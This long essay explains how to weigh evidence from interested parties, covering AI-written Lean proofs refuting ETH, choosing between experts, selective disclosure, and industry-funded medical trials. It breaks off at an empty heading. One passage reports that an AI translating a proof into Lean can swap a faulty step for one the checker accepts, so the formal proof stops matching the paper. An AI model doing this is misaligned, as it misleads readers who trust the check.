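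Both companies sell AI models and gain when people believe that those models can do mathematics. But both also released proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics in which a small program, the kernel, checks every step by the same rules, whoever wrote the proof. Within days Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali, who work at neither company, had posted simpler proofs. A month later Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published an 18-page proof that they describe as elementary and self-contained. Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, quotes their statement that they used ChatGPT extensively but that the main ideas were their own. A specialist can check those 18 pages without trusting ChatGPT or the company that sells it. The theorem would be just as certain if OpenAI had timed its announcement to please investors.

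Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) points out that other copies of Anthropic's models reviewed its Lean proof, and that the three academics OpenAI recruited to examine its paper had given no verdict after a month. These are fair complaints about how the companies checked their long papers. They give a reader little reason to doubt the theorem, because Lean's kernel doesn't rely on the reviewers' opinions and Mazor and Pass's proof doesn't rely on either company's paper.

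### What a proof checker does not settle

Lean confirms that a proof establishes the theorem written in the file, but a person still has to judge whether that is the theorem in the paper. Anthropic acknowledges this in its notes on its proof, which Novaknown quotes: "no machine checks that this file says what the paper says". For the Exponential Time Hypothesis, outsiders have done most of this work. OpenAI's Lean file proves a slightly slower running time than its paper does, but one still fast enough to refute the hypothesis. Stefan Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, read the formal statement and found it correct for that weaker bound. Both companies' Lean proofs also measured time on a different theoretical model of a computer from the one in their papers. In early November an independent replicator, Carlos Toledo, connected the two models with further machine checks, though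 some linking steps are still in prose.

Mismatches between the formal and the informal statement are probably more common than errors by the kernel, the part of Lean that checks proofs. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematics blog Xena, advises readers to run some tests before they rely on Lean code that an AI system wrote. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* lists the post's four tests, which are whether the code states what the page states, whether it compiles, whether it uses only the axioms its authors declare, and whether a second kernel agrees. The site ran these tests on the 26 Lean files behind its own pages. Six kernels accepted every file, but thirteen statements on the pages claimed more than the files proved. A second kernel is still useful because, according to Xena, Lean itself had a soundness bug that could let it accept a proof of something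 false.

A Lean proof may also support a theorem without supporting the argument in the paper. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared OpenAI's written proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, with the Lean version and found that the two do not correspond. An AI system translating a proof succeeds when Lean accepts the result, so it can replace a faulty step with one that works. Bastounis and his colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any computational problem. That result covers every possible text, but a specialist can often settle what one short theorem means by reading it.

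Formalising a written proof can also expose its mistakes. In *A Lean formalisation of the disproof of Ramaekers's conjecture*, Tan (2026) translated another team's paper into Lean without help from a language model and found many errors and omissions in its informal proof. Tan repaired them, so the main results still hold.

A proof can pass a check without anyone understanding it. The entry for Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) on the preprint site Hexagon lists the level of human understanding as "some parts". Fortnow recalls that, as a student, he worked through every step of a difficult proof but had nothing to say when his adviser asked for the intuition behind it.

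The commercial interest matters again when readers judge how useful the theorem is. Szeider calculated that even the version of OpenAI's algorithm with the best bound tries every possible setting on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, a figure that OpenAI's paper does not give. That number has more than 39,000 digits, whereas the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80. Readers can check the figure by running a short script that Szeider released. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the methods in today's practical solvers. He also points out that the result gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, and that the conclusions other researchers drew from the hypothesis may still be true. The theorem is true, but a buyer would be wrong to conclude from the announcement that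 scheduling software was about to get faster.

### Choosing between experts

Many readers can check very little. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asks how a novice can decide between two experts who disagree. He lists five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials, interests and biases, and track records. For example, the code-review company's chief engineer might say the service reduces defects, while an academic who has long argued that automated review is useless says it does not.

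**Arguments.** A novice usually can't judge the technical premises, but can often see whether each side answers the other's objections. If the academic objects that the trial counted only the kinds of defect the service looks for, and the engineer never answers, that is some evidence for the academic. Goldman calls this indirect justification, because the novice infers from the exchange which expert knows more. He warns that smooth, quick answers are a poor guide, since people can learn to give them.

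**Agreement.** Suppose three trade newsletters also recommend the service. Goldman uses Bayes' rule to show when such agreement should count. The likelihood ratio for the company's claim and one newsletter's endorsement together is

(ratio for the company's claim) × P(newsletter endorses | company claims it, service works) / P(newsletter endorses | company claims it, service is useless)

A newsletter that repeats whatever the company says will endorse a service whether or not it works, so both probabilities are 1, the second factor is 1, and the endorsement adds no evidence. The same holds for a newsletter that endorses only 40% of the company's claims, if it does so equally often for good and useless services. Its endorsements don't help a reader tell which services work, even though it looks selective.

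If the white paper has left a reader at 50% and the three newsletters based their articles on it, the reader should stay at 50%. If each newsletter had instead tested the service itself, and each endorsement had an independent likelihood ratio of 4, the odds would rise to 64 to 1, or about 98%. That would be just enough for the medical-device maker, which needed 98% confidence to drop its human reviewers.

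People in the same field often share influences, even if they never speak to each other, so Goldman rejects the philosopher John Pollock's suggestion that people may assume experts are independent until they have a reason to think otherwise. Agreement can still be useful without complete independence. An expert can start from someone else's argument and add evidence by looking hard for flaws in it. Two days after the companies announced their refutations, Fortnow wrote that he had not verified the proof but that it was safe to assume the hypothesis was false. O'Donnell had worked through the argument well enough to write a simpler version, so he would probably have noticed a fatal mistake. His agreement is therefore much stronger evidence than Fortnow's, although both are experts.

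Goldman treats credentials, such as degrees and professional qualifications, as another form of agreement, because established experts once judged that the holder had mastered the field's methods. The chief engineer and the academic probably both have good credentials, so a reader can't use them to choose between the two. Credentials also don't show whether the company ran this trial properly.

**Interests and biases.** If only one of the two experts had a reason to mislead, and the novice had nothing else to go on, Goldman would have the novice trust the other more. He cites a study of new cancer drugs in which 38% of the reports sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The engineer's salary depends on sales, and the academic has ten years of published opinions to defend, so both have a reason to be biased. Goldman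 worries more about a bias that a whole field shares, because the outside experts a novice might consult will share it too.

Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be a novice's best evidence. Few people today can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to look up and see. An expert who keeps getting such predictions right must know something that other people don't. The novice could ask whether the company's earlier products delivered the advertised improvements, and whether tools that the academic dismissed went on to fail. Jurors and hurried buyers seldom have time to find out.

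*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues that novices should give up trying to choose between experts in this way, because trying won't reliably give them a better-justified view. That may be right for many public disputes, but a software team can instead try the service on its own code for a month and count the defects.

### Checklists for unreviewed documents

Librarians and researchers who collect unreviewed documents call them grey literature, meaning material that commercial publishers don't control. Jess Tyndall of Flinders University wrote the *AACODS Checklist* (2010) for judging its authority, accuracy, coverage, objectivity, date and significance. The table applies Tyndall's main questions to the code-review white paper, assuming it names no individual author, describes the trial in one paragraph and has no references.

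| Heading | Question | Answer for the white paper |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Is the person or organisation behind it reputable and expert? | The company knows its product; there is no author to look up |
| Authority | Does it have a detailed reference list? | No |
| Accuracy | Does it state an aim and meet it? | It states one; whether it meets it is the matter in dispute |
| Accuracy | Does it state a method and follow it? | One paragraph is too little to tell |
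| Accuracy | Has it had peer review, or a reputable editor? | No |
| Accuracy | Is the data collection explicit and appropriate? | No; it doesn't explain how the company counted defects |
| Accuracy | Is it representative of work in the field? | The reader would have to find other trials |
| Coverage | Does it state its limits clearly? | No; it omits which programming languages and teams took part |
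| Objectivity | Is the author's standpoint clear? | Yes, it is a sales document |
| Objectivity | Does it seem balanced? | No; it doesn't mention false alarms |
| Date | Does it have a clear date? | Yes |
| Significance | Is it meaningful, and does it add something? | Yes, for a team that is thinking of buying |

Counting the favourable answers would be a mistake, because some questions reveal much more than others. A firm with a useless service can add a date and a list of references as easily as a firm with a good one, so these features have a likelihood ratio close to 1. An exact account of how the company counted defects is more informative, because a firm that botched its trial has a reason to leave out details that critics could attack. Tyndall also recommends judging an unpublished trial with the same tools as a published one, so the team should ask how the company assigned programmers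 to use the service and whether the people counting defects knew who had used it.

The checklist's questions about objectivity do not mention money, and an obvious advertisement passes the one about standpoint. Garousi, Felderer and Mäntylä's 2019 guidelines for software engineering include a question about vested interests. The reader already knows that the answer is yes for the white paper, so the question is more useful for a blog post that praises the service, whose writer may have an undisclosed contract with the company. AACODS also has no question about trials that a company ran but left out, so a reader could complete the whole table without learning that those trials took place.

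## Why is a seller's evidence weaker than the same evidence from a neutral party?

A company can leave a trial out of its white paper without writing anything false. This is the main reason to give a seller's evidence less weight than the same evidence from a neutral party. True evidence selected this way is called filtered evidence. To weigh it, a reader has to consider how the seller chose it as well as what it shows.

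### An arguer who says only true things

Yudkowsky (2007), in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, imagines a clever arguer whose job is to sell a sealed box that may hold a diamond. The arguer may say only true things but can leave things out. The arguer points out that the box has a blue stamp, which is more common on boxes with diamonds than on empty ones. The stamp alone should make a buyer think a diamond is more likely. But with enough signs to choose from, some will suggest a diamond even when the box is empty, and a buyer who takes each one at face value will end up believing whatever the arguer wants.

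Yudkowsky's answer is that the buyer learns that the stamp exists and also that this arguer chose to mention it. He gives the example of a coin that comes up heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, with both equally likely beforehand. Somebody flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. Each head doubles the odds that the coin favours heads, so the report seems to raise them to 8 to 1. Yudkowsky says the right odds could be almost anything, because they depend on how the speaker chose which flips to report. The table gives three cases.

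| Speaker's rule | Chance that the coin favours heads |
|---|---|
| Report flips 4, 6 and 9, whatever they show | 89% |
| Report three of the heads, picked at random, if there are at least three | 59% |
| Report every head and no tails | 6% |

Under the last rule, the other seven flips must have been tails. A neutral tester who decides in advance what to report follows the first rule, while a seller usually follows a rule closer to the other two.

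The Monty Hall puzzle works in the same way. A contestant picks door 1 of three, one of which hides $100,000, and the host opens door 2 to show an empty room. If the host always opens an empty room that the contestant didn't pick, switching to door 3 wins two times in three. If he opens door 2 regardless of what is behind it, doors 1 and 3 are equally likely to hide the money. If he opens a door only when the contestant has already picked the money, the contestant should keep door 1.

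dkl9 (2023) argues in *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero* that a hired arguer's convincing case is still some evidence for a claim. Such a case takes work, and an arguer with ordinary resources can't make one for many false claims, so a convincing case is more likely when the claim is true. The evidence is stronger when the same case would be harder to make for a false claim. In the coin example, a coin that favours tails still produces three or more heads in ten flips 70% of the time, so an arguer who points to three heads has shown very little. Seven or more heads would be stronger evidence, because such a coin produces them only 2% of the time.

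In the comments under his essay, Yudkowsky says that a buyer's belief should rise with each point the arguer makes and drop sharply when the arguer stops, because the buyer then knows that no more points are coming. Suppose there are ten possible signs, each of which appears on two-thirds of boxes with a diamond and one-third of empty boxes, and the arguer names every sign the box shows.

| Points made so far | Belief while the arguer is still talking | Belief once the arguer stops |
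|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | Under 1% |
| 3 | 59% | 6% |
| 5 | 81% | 50% |
| 7 | 97% | 94% |

A white paper is a finished argument, so its reader sees only the evidence the seller chose to include. Suppose a seller claims that a closed box contains a diamond and points to three signs that it does. If the buyer knows that a seller can usually find six or seven such signs when there is a diamond, three can be good evidence that the box is empty. A buyer who doesn't know how many signs to expect can't make this correction.

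One commenter suggested that a buyer should lower their starting belief as soon as a hired arguer begins to speak. Another, g, disagreed, arguing that if lightning struck the arguer after the first sentence, the buyer would have learned almost nothing about the box and should stay at about 50%. g added that people usually put their best arguments first, so a weak opening counts against the claim before the arguer finishes.

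Yudkowsky also warns against using filtering as an excuse to ignore unwelcome arguments. Someone who knows a subject well, including the best arguments on their own side, has no reason to think that an opponent's argument is hiding evidence they haven't seen. A programmer who has read all the published criticism of automated code review can't dismiss a new fact just because a vendor pointed it out. Filtering is most dangerous for a reader who is new to the subject and hears only one side.

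### The best of ten trials

Raising the 20% prior to 80% assumed that the code-review company ran a single trial and would have published the result either way. The 80% would be justified if the trial came from a neutral laboratory that had committed to publishing the one trial it ran.

Suppose that the company ran ten independent trials and published the best. If the service is useless, each trial has a 95% chance of correctly finding nothing, so the chance that all ten find nothing is 0.95^10, or 60%. That leaves a 40% chance of at least one false positive to publish. If the service works and each trial has 80% power, at least one positive result is practically certain. The likelihood ratio is 1 / 0.40, or about 2.5, which raises the 20% prior only to 38%.

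| Trials the company ran | Chance of a positive result to publish if the service is useless | Likelihood ratio | Belief, from a prior of 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 16 | 80% |
| 2 | 10% | 9.8 | 71% |
| 3 | 14% | 7.0 | 63% |
| 5 | 23% | 4.4 | 52% |
| 10 | 40% | 2.5 | 38% |
| 20 | 64% | 1.6 | 28% |
| 50 | 92% | 1.1 | 21% |

The first few hidden trials weaken the evidence most. With fifty, the company could almost always find a favorable result to publish, so the white paper is almost no evidence for its claim.

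A reader rarely knows how many trials a company ran. Suppose one trial and ten trials seem equally likely. The chance that the company has a positive result to publish is then 90% if the service works and 23% if it is useless. The ratio of these chances is 4, which brings the reader's belief that the service works to 50%. The ratio is much closer to the 2.5 for ten trials than to the 16 for one because most false positives come from companies that ran ten trials.

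These figures assume that the trials are independent and that each has a 5% false-positive rate. If the company instead ran one trial and measured ten overlapping outcomes, such as defects per week and defects per thousand lines, a useless service would have between a 5% and a 40% chance of a positive result. If only false improvements count, the false-positive rate is 2.5%, the ratio for the best of ten is 4.5 and the belief is 53%. The calculation also uses only the fact that the published result was positive. If the best of ten trials had a p-value of 0.001 or lower, the ratio would be close to 100 and the belief 96%, because a useless service produces a result that extreme only about 1% of the time in ten attempts.

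*Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2017) shows that selection can make a result more informative if the reader anticipates it and the errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). The largest of ten such measurements is on average 1.54 standard deviations too high, but it varies only 59% as much as a single measurement. A reader who knows that there were ten can subtract the excess and get a better estimate than one measurement would give, but can't tell how much to subtract without knowing the number.

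A company that has run ten trials and published one also knows far more than its readers do. If the service works, about eight of the ten trials should be positive. If it is useless, one positive trial in ten is common, and about 77,000 times as likely as it would be if the service worked. The published trial could come from a company with seven more successes to report or from one with nine failures to hide. A company with more successes has every reason to report them, so a reader who knows that there were ten trials and sees only one should give the claim much less than a 38% chance of being true.

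### How to read a seller's silence

Taken to its limit, this reasoning leads to what economists call unraveling. Suppose that quality runs from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely, and that each company knows its own quality, can prove it at no cost, and wants readers to think as well of it as possible. If readers assume that a silent company has average quality, 0.5, every company above 0.5 will publish. The companies still silent then average 0.25, so readers lower their estimate to 0.25, and every company above that publishes. This continues until only companies with a quality of 0 are silent.

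Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that a reader may get all the relevant information from an interested party alone if the reader thinks strategically and knows which facts matter and what the party wants. For example, if the code-review company's white paper doesn't give the number of false alarms, the reader should assume that the number is high, but only if the reader knows that false alarms matter and that the company counted them.

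Companies often have an innocent reason for silence. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would change their firm's price without helping its competitors. Later economists adopted a model from Dye in which a company may have nothing to disclose and can't prove it. Readers then can't tell a company that is hiding a bad result from one that never ran a trial, so unraveling stops partway and some bad results stay hidden.

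The uniform example shows where it stops. Let p be the probability that the company has results, and s the quality that readers expect of a silent company. A company with results publishes them if its quality is above s and hides them if it is below. The silent companies are therefore a mixture. A fraction 1 − p of all companies have no results, and their average quality is 1/2. A fraction p × s have results that they are hiding, and their average quality is s/2. Readers who understand this expect a silent company to have the average quality of the mixture:

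s = [(1 − p) × 1/2 + p × s × s/2] / [(1 − p) + p × s]

Multiplying out gives p × s² + 2(1 − p) × s − (1 − p) = 0, and the positive solution is

s = √(1 − p) / (1 + √(1 − p))

| Probability that the company has results | Expected quality of a silent company |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 |
| 20% | 0.47 |
| 50% | 0.41 |
| 80% | 0.31 |
| 99% | 0.09 |
| 100% | 0 |

If there is a 0.8 probability that the company has results, its silence should lower a reader's estimate from 0.50 to 0.31. If the probability is only 0.2, the estimate barely moves. A start-up that launched last week may have tested its service only on its own code, so readers can infer little from a missing figure. A large vendor that has sold the service for five years almost certainly has the figure.

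Even when the probability that a company has results is 0.8, a bad company can benefit from hiding them. If its quality is 0.05 and it stays silent, readers will estimate 0.31. Readers also estimate 0.31 for companies that have no results to report, although the average quality of those companies is 0.50.

### Hearing from a second interested party

A reader who can't force the company to disclose may hope that a rival will reveal what it left out. In the theory behind adversarial courts, as Yudkowsky describes it, two biased people are easier to find than one unbiased person, and one side or the other will have a motive to present each piece of evidence. When a question has only two sides, he thinks two opposed arguers are almost as good as one curious inquirer, but many real questions have more. Milgrom and Roberts found that if the parties' interests are opposed enough, competition reduces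 the reader's need for scepticism and background knowledge. In general, though, competition doesn't protect an unsophisticated reader.

*Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) shows that the effect of a second party depends on what it costs to disclose or hide evidence. In the model, each party may or may not have evidence, can hide it but can't falsify it, and wants to push the reader's belief in a known direction. The parties' evidence is independent, given the truth. If disclosing and hiding cost nothing, each party discloses exactly what it would have disclosed alone, and the reader gains from hearing both.

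Disclosure often costs something. Lawyers may have to go through the documents, and publication may reveal secrets to competitors. Suppose that publishing costs the code-review company as much as it would gain if readers raised their estimate of its quality by 0.10. With an 80% chance of having results, adding this cost to the equation above raises the quality at which the company starts to publish from 0.31 to 0.42. Readers then expect a quality of 0.32 from a silent company, so a company at 0.42 would raise their estimate by 0.10 by publishing, just enough to cover the cost.

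Suppose a rival may also publish evidence. The company at 0.42 knows that readers underestimate it when it stays silent, so it expects the rival's evidence to raise their estimate on average. If it expects the estimate to reach 0.36 without its help, publishing gains only 0.06 and is no longer worth the cost. This holds even if the rival wants to make the company look bad, because the company still expects the evidence to move readers towards the truth. Each party therefore discloses less than it would alone, and the reader can end up worse off with two parties than with one. Kartik and colleagues also find that lowering the cost of disclosure helps a reader who hears from one party but can harm a reader who hears from two.

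The result reverses when hiding evidence, rather than publishing it, costs money. In January 2015, for example, American regulators fined Honda $70 million for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims over 11 years. A company facing such a fine and undecided about hiding evidence knows its product is worse than its silence suggests, and it expects other parties' evidence to expose it. This reduces what it gains from hiding evidence, so each party discloses more and the reader always benefits from a second party. A rival vendor is therefore most useful to the reader where the law punishes concealment and least reliable where publishing is expensive.

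Companies also choose whether to produce evidence at all. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) gives an example with two drug companies. Each drug has a 20% chance of working well for any given customer, and each company can release a test that shows customers whether its drug will work well for them. Half of the customers always buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy only if a drug has more than a 50% chance of working well. If neither company releases a test, each sells to 25% of customers. If only one does, it sells to 20% and its rival to 40%. If both do, each sells to 34%.

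Each company does better by staying silent whatever the other does, so customers learn nothing, although both companies would earn more if both released their tests. If each company can test the other's drug, both drugs' results can come out, because exposing the rival's drug raises a company's share from 25% to 40%. Similarly, two code-review vendors who can each test only their own service may both have good reasons to publish nothing.

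### Whether people are sceptical enough

All these models assume that readers draw the right conclusion from silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested that assumption with a simple game in which a sender could reveal private information to a receiver or withhold it. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld was closely related to how they expected receivers to react, and those expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what they hadn't been shown, unless they got repeated feedback. People who read a single white paper rarely get that feedback.

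*Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* describes a related mistake in an experiment where senders had either one attribute or two to disclose. Senders disclosed more unfavourable information when there were two. They expected receivers to grow suspicious of a sender who showed one attribute and left out the other, but receivers did not become more sceptical. The code-review white paper reports fewer defects and doesn't mention false alarms, and many of its readers will probably not be suspicious of the omission either.

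Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026), in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, compared withholding evidence with selecting which evidence to show, in an experiment with 414 students in New York. An urn was red or yellow with equal probability. In the red urn, 45% of the balls bore the letter A, 25% B, 20% C and 10% D, and in the yellow urn the percentages were reversed. The sender saw the urn's colour and some balls drawn from it, and could show the receiver one ball, or three in some sessions. The receiver then estimated the chance that the urn was red. The sender earned more when the estimate was higher, and the receiver earned more on average when it was accurate. Both knew how many balls had been drawn.

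If the sender has no choice of which ball to show, a single A justifies an estimate of 82% (0.45 / 0.55), and receivers gave 82% on average. If the sender always shows the best of 50 balls, an A means almost nothing, because 99% of yellow urns would supply one too. The estimate should then be 50%, but receivers gave 64%. They discounted the evidence about half as much as they should have if every sender had been selective.

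Some senders were reluctant to mislead, so an A was slightly stronger evidence than this calculation suggests. Farina and colleagues allowed for that by comparing receivers' estimates with those of an ideal reader who knew how senders actually behaved. Receivers' estimates were still 10 percentage points too high when senders had 50 balls to choose from and could show one, and also when a sender with only one ball showed nothing.

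Receivers made mistakes of similar size when senders showed nothing and when senders chose which ball to show, but the second situation was much more common. Senders with one ball hid it about a third of the time, whereas senders with ten or fifty almost always found a ball worth showing. Requiring every company to publish a trial would do little good if each company could choose which trial to publish.

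When senders had ten balls, letting them show three instead of one raised the correlation between receivers' estimates and the truth from 0.26 to 0.62. When they had 50, showing three was no better than showing one. Real readers don't know how many trials a company ran, so they probably discount selected evidence even less accurately than these students did.

### Statements against the speaker's interest

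A seller's unfavourable evidence is stronger than the same evidence from a neutral party, for the same reason that its favourable evidence is weaker. Even a mildly favourable result is strong evidence against a claim when it is the best that a motivated person could find. In the urn experiment, a B drawn at random slightly favours the red urn, so the estimated chance of red should be 56%. If a sender who wants a high estimate had ten balls and showed a B, then none of the ten was an A. That happens with only 0.25% of red urns but with 32% of yellow ones, so the estimate should be below 1%.

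The same is true of the company's p-values. Suppose the reader knows that there were ten trials and that the best p-value was between 0.01 and 0.05. If the service had the effect that the trials were designed to detect, the best p-value would fall in that range less than 0.1% of the time, because it would almost always be below 0.01. A useless service would produce a best p-value in that range 31% of the time. So the reader should conclude that the service almost certainly doesn't have that effect, even though the white paper truthfully reports a significant improvement.

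An outright admission can be even stronger evidence. Suppose the white paper says that the service misses most security flaws. Perhaps only 10% of companies with that weakness would admit it, but far fewer companies without it, say 0.1%, would claim to have it. The likelihood ratio is then 100, compared with 16 for one properly run trial, even though most companies with the weakness would have kept quiet.

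The reader has to know what the speaker's interest is. Kingreaper, a commenter on Yudkowsky's essay, pointed out that the rival box's owner might secretly hire the arguer to make a bad case for the first box. A feeble defence or an embarrassing confession would then serve the rival. The admission must also hurt the speaker. A vendor loses no sales by admitting that its service can't read a programming language none of its customers use, and it may look honest enough that readers trust its other claims.

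An admission is also evidence about how the company chooses what to publish. Suppose a rival vendor ran two trials of its own service and published both, one positive and one negative. That result is 3.4 times as likely if the service works as if it is useless, so a 20% prior rises to 46%. The company with a single success and an unknown number of hidden trials ended only slightly higher, at 50%. If the reader is sure that company ran ten trials and published only the best, the probability is 38%, lower than the rival's.

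## How much does commercial funding change the findings of medical research?

*Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* describes hundreds of studies since the mid-1990s that compare trials funded by drug and device companies with other trials. Most trial reports name their funder, and trials of similar drugs are often alike enough to combine. Medical researchers can also often count the trials a company left out, while a reader of a white paper can only guess. Since 2005 leading journals have refused to publish trials that researchers did not register in advance, so outsiders can see which registered trials were never published. And a company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the results of all its mid-stage and late-stage trials, including those it never publishes.

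### The pooled figures

Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), the standard estimate of the funding effect, combined 75 papers covering more than 8,000 trials. Industry-sponsored studies had favourable efficacy results 27% more often than other studies, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values compatible with the data) of 17% to 37%. If 60% of independent studies had favourable results, about 76% of sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies also had favourable conclusions 34% more often, with an interval of 19% to 51%.

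There is too little data on side effects to tell whether sponsorship changes the findings. Only four papers made the comparison. Across them, sponsored studies reported favourable safety results 1.37 times as often as other studies, but the confidence interval ran from 0.64 to 2.93, so the true figure could be anywhere from a third less often to almost three times as often.

The usual quality checks alone would give a reader no reason to distrust a sponsored trial. Cochrane found no difference between sponsored and other studies in how researchers randomised patients, kept track of them or chose which outcomes to report. Sponsored studies did better on blinding, which means hiding from patients and staff who received which treatment. They had a low risk of bias on that item 25% more often.

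An earlier review, *Pharmaceutical industry sponsorship and research outcome and quality* (2003), also found no sign of poorer methods in sponsored research. Its main figure looks much larger because it is an odds ratio, and odds ratios look large when the outcome is common. The odds of a favourable outcome were 4.05 times as high in sponsored studies. If 60% of independent studies were favourable, that would mean 86% of sponsored ones were, which is 1.43 times the proportion.

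*SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for writing trial protocols, cites Cochrane's figures as evidence that industry funding is associated with favourable conclusions.

### Weak comparators

A company can make its drug look better by testing it against a rival drug that is used badly. Heres and colleagues (2006), in *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*, studied trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs with each other. They removed the drugs' names and doses from 30 abstracts of company-funded trials and asked two physicians which drug each abstract favoured. In 27, it was the sponsor's drug. Trials of the same two drugs often reached opposite conclusions, depending on which company had paid. Peer review made no visible difference, since 19 of the 21 abstracts from peer-reviewed publications favoured the sponsor's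 drug.

The doses suggest how this could happen. By the mid-1990s several studies had shown that risperidone worked best at 4 to 8 mg a day and that higher doses added side effects but no benefit. Its manufacturer's trials used 2 to 6 mg, while some competitors' trials allowed up to 12 mg. Trials against olanzapine often stopped at 15 mg, although 20 mg was the most effective dose. Some trials also compared a drug whose dose had to be raised slowly with one that started at full strength, which matters in a trial lasting a few weeks. Reports seldom said whether the trial had excluded patients who had already failed to improve on the older drug.

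A trial with any of these features can still be randomised, blinded and truthfully reported, so the usual quality checks would miss the problem. Heres and colleagues stress that most of the possible biases were subtle and that they could not prove any had changed a result.

A trial's findings can depend on which company paid for it. *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons* (Bero, Oostvogel and colleagues, 2007) examined 192 trials that compared a statin, a type of cholesterol-lowering drug, with another drug. Among the 95 trials with industry funding, the odds of a result favouring the drug under test were about 20 times as high if that drug's maker had paid. The confidence interval runs from 4 to 93, so the exact size of the effect is very uncertain, but even the low end is large. Across all 192 trials, industry funding as such made no clear difference,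 probably because the industry group included the makers of both drugs, whose interests conflict.

### Unpublished trials

Turner and colleagues (2008) compared the antidepressant trials companies ran with the ones doctors could read about. For *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, they took 74 trials of 12 antidepressants from the FDA's files and searched the journals for each one.

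| FDA's view of the trial | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |

A doctor who read every published report would have thought 94% of the trials had succeeded, but the FDA judged that 51% had. The published reports also made the drugs look 32% more effective on average than the full set of trials did, and the difference ranged from 11% to 69% for individual drugs.

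In the table, 37 of the 38 trials that the FDA judged positive (97%) appeared in a journal as positive, as did 11 of the 36 that it judged negative or questionable (31%). A published success therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 3.2. This ratio measures how well a journal article showed whether the trial had succeeded. It is less informative about whether the drug worked, since the FDA had approved all 12 drugs.

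Turner and colleagues could not tell whether the companies had held back the missing trials or the journals had rejected them. They also had no comparison group of trials with other funders, so their study measures how distorted the record of company trials was, but not whether it was more distorted than the record of university trials.

The problem has since become smaller. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the exercise with 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. Journals had published all 15 positive trials as positive. Of the 15 negative trials, 7 (47%) appeared as negative, compared with 11% in the older group. Six were unpublished, five of them trials of vilazodone. The other two appeared only in a joint article that pooled their data and handled patients who dropped out differently than planned. The abstract highlighted the significant result this produced, while the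 two trials' separate failures were on the fifth page of the results.

By the same calculation, the likelihood ratio for a published success rises to 7.5 (15 of 15 against 2 of 15). The exaggeration of the drugs' effects fell by half, from 0.10 to 0.05 standard deviations, and disappeared when the team counted only doses the FDA had clearly approved. Registration rules probably helped, but lawsuits and bad publicity over antidepressants came in the same years, and four drugs are a small sample.

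### Surrogate outcomes

A surrogate outcome is a measurement that stands in for what patients care about, as cholesterol level does for heart attacks. Trials that use surrogates can be smaller and shorter, because more patients have a change in cholesterol than have a heart attack, and the change happens sooner. But a drug can improve the surrogate without helping patients as much as the improvement suggests.

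*The association of funding source on effect size in randomized controlled trials* covers trials that three leading medical journals published between 2013 and 2015. For clinical outcomes, such as death or stroke, the odds of doing well were 1.50 times as high with the new treatment in trials with for-profit funding and 1.27 times as high in the others. The gap was much wider for surrogate outcomes, which stand in for clinical ones: the odds were 3.72 times as high in trials with for-profit funding and about 1.6 times as high in the others.

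Part of that gap may be real. These trials tested different treatments for different diseases, and a company that has developed a drug to change a particular measurement should be good at changing it. Surrogates also can't explain differences between funders when all the trials use them. Of the 192 statin trials that Bero and colleagues examined, 189 measured only surrogates. Those 189 trials can show which statin lowered cholesterol more, but they can't show which one prevents more heart attacks, regardless of who funded them.

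### Spin

Spin is a conclusion more favourable than the data support. Cochrane found that results and conclusions agreed 17% less often in sponsored studies than in others (confidence interval 2% to 30%), based on only six papers.

Animal studies of statins give an unusually clear example. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found larger benefits in the studies without industry money. Yet 18 of 19 industry-sponsored studies concluded in favour of the statin, compared with 21 of 28 of the others. The samples are small, and the difference in conclusions could just about be chance.

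Spin in human trials often comes from what a report emphasises. Heres and colleagues describe reports that detailed the results favouring the sponsor's drug but gave the unfavourable ones a brief sentence at the end of the results section, or left them out. Companies also presented the same trial at several conferences under different first authors, which could make one trial look like several independent ones.

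Estimates of how common spin is vary widely because researchers define it differently. *Inadequate Reporting of Cointerventions, Other Methodological Factors, and Treatment Estimates*, a study of cardiovascular trials, found spin in 14% of trials whose main result was not significant, and cites another team that found it in 57% of abstracts. Spin is the easiest of these mechanisms for readers to avoid, because they can read the main result and ignore the conclusion without losing much.

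### Innocent explanations

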